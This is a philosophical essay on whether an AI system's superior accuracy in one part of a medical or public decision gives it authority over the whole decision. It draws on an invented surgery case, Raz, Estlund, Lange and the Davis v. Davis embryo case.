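# Expertise in one part of a decision and authority over the whole

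## What a composite decision is and what authority over it means

A composite decision is a single decision whose right answer depends on parts that call for different kinds of competence. For example, whether to operate on a frail patient depends on what surgery is likely to do, what the patient would count as a good outcome, and details of the patient's life that no study records. Sentencing an offender and closing schools in an epidemic are also composite decisions. The same person is rarely best at every part, so someone has to work out whose judgement should prevail. Philosophers have long argued about whether superior knowledge gives anyone a right to rule, and AI raises the narrower question of whether a system that predicts outcomes better than any doctor should therefore lead on the decision to treat.

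### An invented case

The following case is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Two elderly patients, A and B, have the same condition, and each could have surgery. Suppose surgery has only two outcomes, full recovery and death. Full recovery has a value of 1, death has a value of 0, and u is the value a patient puts on life without surgery. If p is the chance of full recovery, the average value of surgery is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so surgery is right if p exceeds u. A doctor can find u by asking how high the chance of recovery would have to be before the patient would take the risk. Decision analysts call this question the standard gamble.

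An AI system trained on the records of many similar patients puts the chance at 0.80 for both A and B. It assumes that u is 0.60 for everyone. The doctor, going by the same records, puts the chance at 0.65. But the doctor also knows that both patients live alone, with nobody to help them through the weeks after an operation. This isn't in the records, and it lowers the chance by 0.08. The doctor has also asked each patient for u; A answered 0.75 and B answered 0.65. Suppose the AI has read the records correctly. The correct chance is then 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72.

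| Who decides | Chance used | Patient A (u = 0.75) | Patient B (u = 0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.72 | No surgery | Surgery |
| AI alone, with u at 0.60 | 0.80 | Surgery (wrong) | Surgery (right) |
| Doctor alone | 0.57 | No surgery (right) | No surgery (wrong) |
| AI's 0.80 with the doctor's other knowledge | 0.72 | No surgery (right) | Surgery (right) |

The doctor and the AI each make one mistake. The doctor gets B wrong only because of a poor forecast. The AI gets A wrong because both its chance and its u are wrong, and correcting only one would not change its decision. With the right chance and the wrong u, it would compare 0.72 with 0.60, and with the right u and the wrong chance, it would compare 0.80 with 0.75, so it would operate in either case.

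### The three parts

The technical part of a decision is what is likely to happen under each option, as far as general evidence and recorded data can show. In the surgery case, this is the 0.80. The contextual part consists of facts about the particular case that the general evidence and the records do not contain, such as that both patients live alone. The moral part is how much each outcome matters, to whom, and which acts are ruled out whatever the outcome. In the surgery case, u covers most of the moral part, but not all of it. Comparing p with the patient's own u, rather than with what the family or an insurer would prefer, is also a moral choice, and so is the rule that a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, however good the odds.

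The line between the moral and the contextual part is unclear in one case. Patient A would want a 75% chance before risking surgery. This is a fact about A that the doctor learned by asking, much as the doctor might learn that A lives alone. But it belongs to the moral part because it determines how much the outcomes matter, whereas living alone changes only how likely they are.

A judge has supremacy in a part if it is reliably more accurate on that part than every other available judge. One good forecast could be luck, so in the surgery case we have to suppose that the AI is more accurate than the doctor on the technical part across many patients. The AI would also lose its supremacy if a more accurate forecaster became available.

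Medicine independently reached much the same division. *Tacit knowledge as the unifying factor in evidence based medicine* quotes a textbook definition by David Sackett and four co-authors, who describe evidence-based medicine as the integration of research evidence, clinical expertise and patient values. By clinical expertise they mean a doctor's ability to identify quickly each patient's condition, individual risks and personal values. *Evidence-based orthopaedics* replaces clinical expertise with "clinical circumstances", which shifts the emphasis from the doctor's skill to the facts themselves. This difference matters once an AI is involved, because a doctor can type a fact into a system, but the ability to notice which facts matter is harder to hand over. Under both definitions, research evidence alone does not settle treatment, a point that *Physicians' and patients' choices in evidence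 based practice* (Haynes, Devereaux and Guyatt, 2002) makes in its subtitle, "Evidence does not make decisions, people do".

Most cases are less clear than the one with A and B. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung, a history of gastrointestinal bleeding and chronic kidney disease. Blood thinners could prevent further clots or cause a dangerous bleed, and clinical guidelines leave the choice open. An AI system recommends a full dose. The doctor, who has heard the patient's worries after bad experiences with such drugs, prefers no treatment and close monitoring. Unlike the case with A and B, this one has no evident correct answer. Pozzi and colleagues assume only that the system performs about as well as human clinicians, so their case tests something weaker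 than supremacy. But as in the surgery case, the AI and the doctor draw on different information and are prone to different errors.

### Believing an expert and obeying one

When the AI and the doctor disagree about the chance of recovery, it is easy to confuse what the doctor should believe with who gets to decide what happens to the patient.

The question of belief concerns epistemic authority, which a source has on a subject when one has reason to believe its judgement over one's own. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, ties this status to a domain, so a virologist's authority on viruses does not normally extend to other fields. He calls an authority "ultimate" if it has no superiors in the domain, and "unique" if it has no equals either. Supremacy in a part comes close to unique authority, but Jäger also requires a substantial gap. A person who is right 80% of the time is not normally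 an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. A judge could have supremacy by a margin that small, and others would then gain little by deferring. Expertise is not enough for epistemic authority either, since, as Popowicz points out in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, one can recognise somebody as an expert in astrology without having any reason to believe their predictions.

Popowicz sets out an influential view, from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, of how far to defer to an authority's beliefs. She holds that an authority's belief should replace one's own reasons on the matter rather than be weighed alongside them, since any mixing moves the result back towards the less reliable judge. The surgery case partly supports her view. If the doctor averages 0.80 and 0.65, the result is 0.725, or 0.645 after the deduction for living alone. This is just below B's 0.65, so the doctor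 still withholds an operation that B should have. Adopting the AI's 0.80 outright would have avoided the mistake. But a doctor who let the 0.80 replace everything, including the knowledge that the patients live alone, would wrongly operate on A.

So replacement works only inside the part of the decision where the AI has supremacy. Even there, it assumes that the doctor's 0.65 rests on nothing the AI has missed. Pozzi and colleagues would drop the idea of epistemic authority here altogether, for clinicians as well as for AI, because medical evidence needs weighing against other evidence and an authority's word is supposed to make that weighing unnecessary. Their argument seems right about a whole treatment plan but has less force against taking a single number on trust.

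Authority over a decision is the standing to settle what happens, so that others have reason to comply even when they disagree. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund defines authority as the moral power of one agent to require or forbid actions by others through commands. Such authority can bind people who think it has decided wrongly. In Estlund's example, a jailer may not free a convicted prisoner just because he disagrees with the jury. Estlund also holds that a doctor's right to decide on and perform procedures comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from the doctor's expertise. If B refused surgery, B would be choosing badly by B's own standards, but the surgeon would still have no right to operate.

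Philosophers disagree about whether knowledge can ever give someone this kind of standing. Jäger mentions the head of a fire department, who has executive authority because of what she knows about fires, but somebody also had to appoint her. *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas 2011) compares two people who have the same information. A stranger has, unasked, gathered very accurate information about a person's life and gives an instruction that could change it. A life coach, whom the person hired to gather the same information, also gives an instruction. Many people would feel that only the coach's instruction carries any authority. One explanation, in the spirit of the philosopher Stephen Darwall, is that only the coach has an agreement with the person, and that knowledge alone never gives anyone the standing to make demands. Joseph Raz, who grounds authority in helping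 people act on reasons they already have, can explain the same reaction by trust, since the person has good grounds to rely on the coach and none to rely on the stranger.

Star and Delmas agree with Raz, and they suggest that an alarm clock might have practical authority over a sleeper. The two explanations lead to different conclusions about an AI in a hospital, because a long public record of accuracy could give patients good reason to trust the system even if none of them had agreed to its authority.

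### Grades of authority

Authority over a decision also comes in degrees. An adviser offers a judgement that someone else can reject. The holder of a veto can block an option but cannot replace it with another. Someone who leads makes the judgement that stands unless a person with the power to override it does so. Someone who decides alone cannot be overridden.

Medicine already has a working scale of this sort. The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes the codes that physicians use to report their services, and AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which an editorial panel revised in May 2026, guides the wording of codes for services that involve AI. "Assistive" software supplies data for a physician to interpret. "Augmentative" software works out a score or index but draws no conclusion from it. "Autonomous" software reaches conclusions of its own, at three levels:

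- At Level I it recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician has to accept or reject the recommendation.
- At Level II the physician gets a reasonable opportunity to stop the impending action before it takes effect, for example through an alert.
- At Level III the software starts the action itself and continues unless a physician steps in.

In the AMA's AI taxonomy, software at Level I gives advice, software at Level II is subject to a physician's veto, and software at Level III leads unless a physician overrides it. No level lets software decide alone, since even Level III requires physicians to review how it performs. Nor does any level give software a veto over a physician. The scheme is in regular use. *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, from the AMA, counts 43 codes classified under it, compared with one code for AI in 2021. The scheme is designed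 for accurate reporting and does not specify which level a given decision should have.

Moving an AI up or down such a scale does not by itself produce better decisions. Suppose the AI leads on A and B and the doctor may override it. A doctor who works from 0.57 and overrides the AI whenever they disagree cancels both operations and gets B wrong, as would happen without the AI. A doctor who never overrides gets A wrong. A doctor who accepts the AI's figure of 0.80 and supplies the rest of the decision gets both right, and would do equally well if the AI only advised.

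Much then depends on what the AI reports. In *Computer knows best?* (2019), Rosalind McDougall discusses IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, and warns of value judgements that are "fixed and covert". The AI's 0.60 is fixed, and it is also covert if the AI reports only that the surgeon should operate. *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* objects that McDougall fails to distinguish advice from decision-making. The distinction matters because a doctor can correct an adviser's assumption about u before anyone acts on it, but only if the adviser states the chance of recovery separately from the recommendation.

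### The inference under test

The argument for putting the AI in charge of the surgery decision runs as follows:

1. The AI is the best available judge of one part of the decision.
2. So the AI is the best available judge of the whole decision.
3. So the AI is entitled to decide.

Neither "so" follows logically. Patient A's case shows that the best judge of the technical part can be wrong about the whole when a weaker forecaster is right, although one error each cannot show who would make fewer mistakes over many patients. Estlund calls the move from step 2 to step 3 the expert/boss fallacy, which is inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge alone. His short statement of it, *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), answers an imagined argument that economists should get more votes because they know best. He argues that this argument lacks a principle tying expertise to authority.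 He considers the principle that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws, and finds it implausible because we could then settle whether Catholics had a right to rule just by finding out whether they were correct.

The political argument that Estlund attacks is shorter than the one about the AI. It concerns people who supposedly know what should be done, all things considered. *Estlund on Epistocracy* explains that some critics of this argument deny that political knowledge is unequal, whereas Estlund denies that unequal knowledge brings authority. The AI in the surgery case starts with superior knowledge of only one part of the decision, so the argument for its authority needs an additional step, which critics can also dispute.

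Four positions on who should decide differ over these steps. Those who would let the most accurate judge lead accept the move to step 3 and treat step 2 as a matter of evidence, so the AI should lead if it makes fewer mistakes on whole decisions. Those who hold that expertise gives no right to decide reject step 3 but can accept everything before it. Those who would give each part of the decision to its best judge deny step 2 but keep a local version of step 3, in which the AI has the last word on the technical part and no say over the rest. Those who want a separate judge of the whole also deny step 2, and they do not think that being the best judge of one part should give anyone authority over the decision. They think the right person to combine the 0.80, the 0.08 and the patient's u may not be the best judge of any of them.

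## The case for letting the most accurate judge lead

Anyone who wants the most accurate judge to lead has to explain why knowing better should give a judge the right to decide. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers an explanation in his service conception, which Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, describes as the most prominent theory of legitimate authority. Raz holds that authority is legitimate when it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. A more accurate judge can help more, and whether the judge is a person makes no obvious difference.

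### Raz's service conception

Raz begins with the ordinary idea that authority is a right to rule. A command from a legitimate authority creates a duty, and Raz thinks a duty combines two reasons. Suppose a police officer tells a driver to turn back because of a flood. The driver now has a reason to turn back. She also has what Raz calls an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons, such as her impression that the road is passable.

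It is not obvious why a driver with a mind of her own should accept this. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one's will to that of another. His answer has three main conditions:

- The normal justification thesis requires that people would follow the reasons that already apply to them better by letting the authority's commands guide them than by not doing so.
- The independence condition requires that, on the matter in question, getting it right is more important than deciding for oneself.
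- The dependence thesis requires the authority to base its commands on the reasons that already apply to the people it commands.

*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani 2021) applies these conditions to a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member wants the club to run well, and the board knows more than she does about managing a marina, so she serves her own aims better by following its rules. If she doesn't care about water toys, she also loses nothing important by letting the board decide. But if the choice were an important exercise of her autonomy, the independence condition might fail, and the board would then have no authority over her on that matter.

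When the conditions hold, the board's rule replaces the member's own weighing of the arguments for and against water toys. Raz calls this pre-emption and compares it to a court judgment that closes a case. Ideally, the board has already considered the members' reasons, so a member who weighs them again alongside the rule would count them twice.

Consent has only a small role in this theory. As Kirby explains, Raz thinks it can make the difference for an authority that almost meets the conditions, but it generally cannot make up for failing them. Many critics think this leaves something out. Raz discusses the common complaint that political authority needs a special bond between rulers and the ruled, and Estlund makes a related objection to inferring authority from knowledge.

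### From one part to the whole decision

Under the normal justification thesis, an AI's authority depends on the person and the kind of matter. It might have authority over a junior doctor but none over a specialist who forecasts better than it does, and its authority might cover surgery but not pain relief. Placani notes that an exclusionary reason can defeat even very weighty reasons within its jurisdiction, but cannot exclude even trivial ones outside it. In the surgery case, an AI with authority over the recorded evidence could therefore displace only the doctor's 0.65.

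The normal justification thesis could still support letting the AI lead on the whole decision, because it can also apply to whole decisions directly and doesn't require a judge to be best at every part. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients like A and B, who all live alone and have a correct chance of recovery of 0.72. They differ only in u, the value they put on life without surgery. As before, the doctor works from 0.57, and the AI compares 0.80 with an assumed u of 0.60, so it always recommends surgery.

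| Patient's u | Patients | Correct answer | Doctor alone | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | 50 | Surgery | Right | Right |
| Between 0.57 and 0.72 | 30 | Surgery | Wrong | Right |
| Above 0.72 | 20 | No surgery | Right | Wrong |

The doctor makes 30 mistakes and the AI makes 20. If all mistakes are equally bad, the doctor would do better by obeying the AI than by deciding alone, even though the AI knows nothing about the patients' values or home lives. If there were instead 20 patients in the middle group and 30 in the last, the doctor would do better alone. So being best at one part of a decision can be enough to make a judge better overall, if errors in that part spoil more decisions than errors in the other parts.

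Raz, however, asks whether people do better by following a command than by not following it, and a doctor who doesn't obey the AI can still use its forecast. If the doctor subtracts 0.08 from the 0.80 and compares the result with each patient's own u, all 100 decisions are right. Obeying the AI would then make the doctor's decisions worse. The case for obedience is stronger where doctors cannot use the forecast in this way, perhaps because they have no time or keep drifting back towards their own forecasts.

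A system that assumes a u of 0.60 for everyone also conflicts with the dependence thesis, because it ignores A's reluctance to risk surgery, which is one of A's reasons. Placani says that Raz allows authorities to serve people's reasons indirectly, so a standard value might be acceptable in an emergency when nobody can ask A. But this does not excuse a hospital that has time to ask. An AI that asked every patient for u would come closer to meeting the thesis, though it would then be doing more than the technical part.

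The independence condition, by contrast, protects patients more than it protects doctors. Whether to risk death is among the most personal choices A will ever make, and it may be better for A to make it badly than to have someone else make it well. A doctor who decides about A's operation is not shaping the doctor's own life in the same way. So Raz's theory more easily supports an AI that leads people who decide others' cases, such as doctors or officials, than one that overrules a patient.

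### The duty to use the best method

People who decide on behalf of others may also owe them the best available method of deciding. The philosopher Jason Brennan defends a related principle in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that incompetent decisions are presumptively unjust when they deprive people of life, liberty or property, or seriously harm their prospects. He adds that a competent method, where available, should presumptively replace an incompetent one. The psychologist Paul Meehl had gone further in 1986. He thought it unethical to use a less efficient way of forecasting something important about a patient or a criminal just because it felt warmer to the forecaster.

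Brennan's principle sets a minimum standard, which a competent doctor can meet even if an AI is more accurate. Meehl's point applies to competent forecasters too, and it is hard to dismiss in the case of patient B, who would miss out on surgery because of the doctor's poor forecast. B could reasonably complain if the hospital had a better forecast and ignored it. Because this complaint is about the forecast, the hospital could answer it by making sure the doctor used the AI's 0.80, without giving the AI any say over the rest of the decision.

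Legal scholars have debated a stronger version of the same idea. EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. In an article published in 2020, the law professor Aziz Huq argued that people should instead have a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Cary Coglianese, another law professor, defends Huq's view in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024). The two of them answer the usual objections to machine decisions by asking how humans compare:

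- People complain that machines are opaque, but officials also make many decisions without giving reasons, such as stopping someone on the street.
- Algorithms can be biased, but so can people, and engineers can at least in principle correct an algorithm's bias mathematically.
- Being judged by a machine may seem degrading, but so may a hurried hearing before an official who dislikes you.

Huq concludes that the remedy for a flawed machine decision is a better machine decision, not review by an unreliable human. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, calls this the Better Decision Argument and reports its supporters' claim that the relevant limits on machines are technical, not normative. On this view, a biased or disrespectful system needs more engineering, but nothing about the decision itself requires a human. Supporters add that human judgement is always involved. Somebody chose the 0.60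 in the surgery case before the AI was used on any patient, so the dispute is partly about when people should make such choices.

Cox rejects the argument, but she removes one of the main objections to it, which is that machines shouldn't replace judges because only a human can give an explanation that matches how the decision was actually made. She imagines a judge who is torn equally between two legal theories that give opposite answers, each of them obvious if the theory is right. The judge might rationally flip a coin, but the written ruling could not sensibly mention it, because under either theory the case is not a toss-up. The judge would have to give other reasons, so even a conscientious human's explanation can differ from the real basis of the decision. The example doesn't show that human explanations usually differ in this way, only that the problem is not unique to machines.

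Cox's own objection is that we may not know what a better decision would be, a problem she calls normative uncertainty. A self-driving car might predict perfectly who would be hurt if it swerved, and its designers could still be unsure whether it should swerve. More data about the crash would not help them. Cox thinks supporters of the Better Decision Argument respond by just picking an objective for the machine, which ignores how much is at stake if they pick wrongly. Human judges face the same uncertainty, so her objection doesn't show that humans should always decide. She asks how many cases a single choice of values should govern. For cars, she thinks a rule made in advance is probably unavoidable, because nobody has time to deliberate during a crash. In court, the point may be to confront hard cases one at a time.

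In The Regulatory Review article, Huq and Coglianese concede that machines may do worse than people at fundamental value choices and in one-off circumstances. This concession matters even more for composite decisions, because the exceptions are close to the moral and contextual parts of those decisions. The argument is therefore strongest when those parts are small or easy, such as in deciding whether someone meets a fixed test for a benefit, and weaker for a decision like A's. Cox suspects that the exception for values will be challenged now that AI systems can write plausible moral arguments, though whether their moral judgement is any good is a separate question.

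### Whether an AI's output should replace one's own reasons

The debate about AI as an epistemic authority concerns belief, so it bears on what the doctor should think before anyone decides who is in charge. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) follows Jäger in holding that a source is an authority only relative to a person, a domain, a time and a goal. Epistemic authority is therefore as limited in scope as practical authority. Lange thinks some AI systems could qualify, and he considers a view he calls AI Preemptionism, which applies to these systems Zagzebski's position that an authority's belief should replace one's own reasons.

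The main support for AI Preemptionism is the track-record argument. Suppose an AI and a doctor answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about patients, and the AI gets 90 right while the doctor gets 70. Suppose they disagree on 30 questions. Exactly one of them is right on each of these, so the AI must be right on 25 and the doctor on 5 to produce the gap of 20. The doctor would get 90 right by always following the AI. Overriding it on 6 of the 30 at random would, on average, lose 5 correct answers and gain 1, for a total of 86.

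The doctor can beat 90 only by overriding the AI mostly on the five questions where the doctor is right. The doctor's confidence helps only if it is stronger on those five than on the other 25. Lange adds that some AI systems don't get tired, can improve faster than a person, and may face fewer conflicts of interest.

Lange nevertheless rejects AI Preemptionism, for three reasons. An AI's output may not reflect everything the user knows, and the AI's general success may lead users to assume that it does. Users may also get stuck relying on a bad source of information, because an AI doesn't show the hesitation or obvious incoherence that can reveal that a human expert is unreliable. Finally, many systems don't give reasons for their outputs, so a doctor who drops the medical reasoning behind a diagnosis and accepts the system's answer may end up not understanding the case.

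His alternative is a "total evidence" view, on which the AI's output is one reason among others. In practice the user still defers to the AI by default, but should withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

- The question falls outside the domain in which the AI has been shown to work.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
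- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Lange's rule is closer to pre-emption than its name suggests. In the surgery case, none of the four situations gives the doctor a reason to move the AI's 0.80 towards 0.65. The fourth lets the doctor subtract 0.08 because the patient lives alone, and the first rules out deferring to the AI's u of 0.60. The rule therefore leads to the same decisions as pre-emption limited to the recorded evidence.

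The difference matters more when the doctor doesn't know what the AI has considered. Suppose the records did include living arrangements, and the AI's 0.80 already allowed for them. The correct chance would then be 0.80, and A, with a u of 0.75, should have surgery. A doctor who subtracted another 0.08 would get 0.72 and wrongly turn A away. Lange worries that users will overestimate what an AI has considered, but underestimating it can be just as harmful. A list of the information behind each forecast would help with both mistakes, and a hospital could reasonably require one before asking its doctors to defer to the AI.

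### Whether an AI can be an authority at all

Other philosophers doubt that AI systems are the right kind of thing to have epistemic authority. Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. But they think that a person who uses an AI system successfully can form a "hybrid" agent with it, and that this agent can be both an expert and an authority. According to the University of Zurich's *New Publication* notice about the paper, they also allow AI itself a weak form of authority in some contexts.

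Someone who wants the most accurate judge to lead could accept most of this. The track-record argument depends on the AI being right more often, which it can be without understanding why. But understanding may matter in unusual cases, because someone who knows why a treatment works is more likely to notice when it won't. The idea of a hybrid agent also fits the results for the 100 patients, where the AI's forecast and the doctor's other knowledge together produced no mistakes, but it gives little support to letting an AI lead by itself.

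Boisseau (2026) argued against comparing AI with human experts. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply that the comparison was meant to show that AI could be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not to prove that it is an expert. They also suggest that AI may be a novel case of something that can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Their first point seems right for the surgery case, because B needs someone to use the better forecast, whether or not we call its source an expert.

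Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026) raise a more practical worry in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*. Building on Popowicz, they argue that authority in medicine comes from its scientific method, which looks for causes. Medical AI finds statistical patterns, so they conclude that doctors should treat it as a useful tool, not an authority, as long as medicine seeks causes as well as accurate correlations.

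Their worry applies to the technical part, because a decision to operate depends on what surgery would cause. Suppose surgeons in the past operated mostly on stronger patients. An AI trained on the results could predict very accurately how those patients fared and still be too optimistic about a frail patient whom the surgeons would have turned away. Its record would not reveal the problem, because it would include few such patients. Researchers can test forecasts against randomised trials or use methods designed to estimate causal effects, so this is not a reason to deny authority to every AI. But accuracy on past records is not enough to justify supremacy in the technical part.

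### Accuracy that others can recognise

To lead on the whole surgery decision, the AI has to be more accurate on whole decisions than the alternatives, including a doctor who uses its forecast. Other people also need some way of knowing that it is. Raz, whom Kirby quotes, writes that "to exist authorities must be knowable." Kirby takes this to mean that people must believe the authority meets the other conditions, and that a reasonable inquiry would confirm their belief. People who obey the authority are then still using their own judgement, because they have judged that it does better.

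Kirby finds that other parts of Raz's work suggest the opposite, since Raz also holds that people can have reasons for action that they know nothing about. Without the knowability requirement, an AI could have authority over patients who had never seen any evidence that it worked. That would be a strange result for a theory that presents authority as a service, and of little use in a hospital, where doctors and patients have to decide which source to follow.

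Forecasts are much easier to check than whole decisions. If an AI gives many patients a 0.80 chance of recovery from surgery and they all have the surgery, about 80% should recover. But if the correct chance is 0.72 and surgery is right for 100 patients, about 28 of them will still die, and their deaths don't show that anyone decided wrongly. The outcomes also can't show whether 0.60 or 0.75 was the right u for A. A hospital could compare the AI's decisions with those of a panel of senior doctors, but agreement wouldn't show that the AI was better than the panel.

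Placani raises similar doubts about Raz's own conditions. People may be unable to tell whether an authority improves their decisions, because what counts as the right decision can be vague. They may also have no common scale for comparing the benefit of better decisions with the value of deciding for themselves. She thinks they may at most be justified in acting as if the authority were legitimate, not in believing that it is.

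Lange expects that few current AI systems will easily meet even his conditions for deference in belief. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems come close when they have passed rigorous clinical validation and doctors have a way to question odd results. Such a system answers a limited question, and a biopsy or a later scan can often show whether it was right. If an AI recommends surgery for one patient, a hospital can partly check the recommendation by asking what the patient values and seeing whether it fits. A decision to close schools affects many people who weigh learning, income and health differently, so they could disagree about whether an AI's decision was the most accurate one even if it forecast the epidemic perfectly.

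## The case that expertise does not give a right to decide

Even if people agreed on who the most accurate judge was, they could still deny that this judge should decide. Some object on grounds of competence, arguing that an expert in the technical part of a decision may be no better than anyone else at the rest. Others object on grounds of standing, arguing that even an expert who is right about everything may have no right to decide for other people. If AI systems became excellent judges of moral questions, the objection about competence would lose its force against them, but the objection about standing would not.

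### Experts outside their field

In 1973 the bioethicist Robert Veatch coined the term "generalisation of expertise" for the habit of treating technical experts as if they were also experts on the value questions in their field. The habit is easy to miss in medicine because it is built into ordinary medical language. In *Patient, Heal Thyself* (2009), Veatch objected to phrases such as "medically indicated" and "treatment of choice" because no fact about what a drug does can by itself show that anyone should take it. A doctor who tells a patient that surgery is indicated has combined a forecast with a view about how much risk the patient should accept, and only the forecast comes from medical training.

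The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne describes a wider problem in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019). Trespassers are competent in one field but pass judgement in another, where they are not. One of Ballantyne's examples is Linus Pauling, a brilliant chemist who made claims about vitamin C that medical researchers rejected. Ballantyne pays particular attention to "hybridized" questions, which need evidence or skills from more than one field. Composite decisions raise such questions, so anyone who answers them alone is likely to trespass somewhere. An ethicist who guesses at A's chance of recovery trespasses as much as a surgeon who guesses at u, the value A puts on life without surgery. Trespassers often don't notice that they are trespassing, because it takes some competence in a field to see how much one is missing.

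People can guess from a surgeon's job title where the surgeon's competence ends. Users of a general-purpose AI system have no such clue, because it answers questions about blood clots and about values in the same fluent style.

### Davis v. Davis

In a 1989 Tennessee divorce case, trial judge Dale Young let a scientist's testimony settle a moral question. Mary Sue and Junior Davis agreed about everything except seven frozen embryos at a fertility clinic. She wanted to use them to become pregnant, while he wanted to leave them frozen until he decided whether to become a father outside marriage. Young said he relied more heavily on the expert witnesses than on the couple, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989).

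Five experts testified, as Spielman and Agich recount in *The Future of Bioethics Testimony*. Four of them called the embryos "preembryos", a term that fertility specialists used for the first 14 days after fertilisation. The fifth, the French geneticist Jérôme Lejeune, insisted that science recognised no such distinction, and he called the embryos "tiny persons". When the case reached the Tennessee Supreme Court, Justice Daughtrey's opinion in *Davis v. Davis* (1992) reconstructed how Young had reasoned from this testimony:

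1. There is no distinction between an embryo and a preembryo.
2. So Lejeune must also be right that human life begins at conception.
3. So the embryos are children.
4. So the court should do what is best for the children, which is to let them be born.

Young therefore gave Mary Sue Davis "custody". A geneticist can speak with some authority about step 1. But step 2 doesn't follow from it, because showing that two words refer to the same thing doesn't show what that thing is. Step 3 needs a moral or legal judgement about what counts as a child, which genetics can't supply. The Supreme Court ruled for Junior Davis. It noted that Lejeune had no background in infertility or medical ethics, and found "a profound confusion between science and religion" in his testimony. Even Leadership University, which republished the testimony and called it stunning, conceded that a good deal of it went beyond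 science.

The experts on the other side could have led the court into a similar mistake. The American Fertility Society defended its terminology partly by pointing out that each cell of an eight-cell embryo could still develop into a complete adult, so the embryo is not yet a single individual. A judge who concluded from this fact alone that embryos have no rights would also have let biologists answer a moral question. The Supreme Court accepted the Society's terminology but said the terminology did not decide the case, and looked to statutes and earlier rulings for the embryos' legal status.

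Spielman and Agich treat the case as an example of Veatch's problem and compare it with *Wetherill v. University of Chicago* (1983). In *Wetherill*, two women claimed that the university had exposed them to a drug before birth, in an experiment their mothers knew nothing about. They called an ethics professor to testify about informed consent. The university objected that he was not a doctor, but the court found him "eminently qualified", because the question was what ethical practice at the time required doctors to disclose. So a witness has to be competent on the precise question, whatever their profession. By this standard, an AI's excellent record on chances of recovery would support its 0.80 in the surgery case, but not its assumption that u is 0.60.

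### What the person affected knows

The people who live with the results of a decision may sometimes judge the whole better than experts do. In Book III of the *Politics*, Aristotle remarks that the person who lives in a house judges it better than its builder, a steersman judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook. In the surgery case, A, unlike the surgeon, knows what daily life with the condition is like.

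But the occupant of a house may not notice that the foundations are cracking. A has also never had the operation, so someone who has may be a better judge of what recovery feels like. Aristotle's remark supports listening to users about use, which is only one part of most decisions.

Groll (2011), in *What Health Care Providers Know*, argues that Veatch took his doubts about doctors too far. By then Veatch held that every clinical decision includes a value judgement, and that doctors can almost never claim to know what is best for a patient. Groll is willing to accept the first claim but rejects the second. He imagines Mr Johnson, a diabetic patient who is likely to die unless a surgeon amputates his infected little toe. Johnson is mentally competent and refuses, and Groll considers different reasons he might have:

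- Johnson thinks he will recover without the operation. He and his doctor want the same outcome, and medical evidence can show that he is wrong about how to get it.
- Johnson thinks God will cure him. If he means that God generally cures this kind of gangrene, the doctor can point out that patients who refuse amputation generally don't recover. If he means only that God will cure him in particular, no evidence about other patients will settle the matter.
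- Johnson would rather die with ten toes than live with nine. He and the doctor disagree about the goal itself, and no medical study could resolve that.

Doctors have no special expertise about whether keeping all ten toes is worth dying for. But Groll points out that someone can know something without having special expertise about it. Most people can see that Johnson is making a bad choice, and so can his doctor. The doctor may reasonably try to change his mind, but without claiming that medical training settles the question.

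Groll's reply limits what the objection about competence can show. Being the best forecaster doesn't qualify a judge to set u, but the judge might still get u right. The objection also can't explain why Johnson may refuse the operation whatever his reason, which Groll takes to be uncontroversial. Johnson keeps that right even if the doctor knows better than he does about both the treatment and the goal, so the right can't depend on his knowing better.

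### Estlund's missing premise

Estlund's objection to rule by experts has the same structure. The argument he opposes has four steps, which the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen sets out in *Estlund on Epistocracy* roughly as follows:

1. Political questions have true answers.
2. Only a small elite knows them.
3. If there are true answers, the people who know them should rule.
4. So the elite should rule.

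Step 3 is the missing premise that Estlund finds implausible. He proposes instead that superior knowledge can justify authority only if the claim to that knowledge is acceptable to all qualified points of view. He counts a wide range of views as qualified, including many mistaken ones, but none that are crazy or vicious. He conjectures in Cato Unbound that no claim by one group of citizens to know better than the rest would pass this test.

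Economists given extra votes might share a trait that distorts their moral views more than their training improves those views. Researchers can control for race, class, gender and religion, but there may be other biases that nobody has identified. Estlund doesn't claim that there are, but he thinks a reasonable citizen could suspect it, and that this is enough for the citizen to reject the economists' claim to rule. A citizen could suspect the same of an AI system, since its training may have given it biases that its developers haven't found.

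The economist Bryan Caplan, whose work on irrational voters prompted the exchange in Cato Unbound, objected that majorities boss people around as much as experts would. Estlund replied in *On Bosses* that there can be legitimate bosses, but "because I know best" does not make anyone a legitimate boss. Caplan answered in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that it is at least a better reason than "because there are more of us". He also suspected Estlund of arguing in a circle. If reasonable views are just popular ones, Estlund's test favours democracy by definition. If they aren't, Caplan can say that many of the public's economic views are unreasonable, so its objections to experts don't count.

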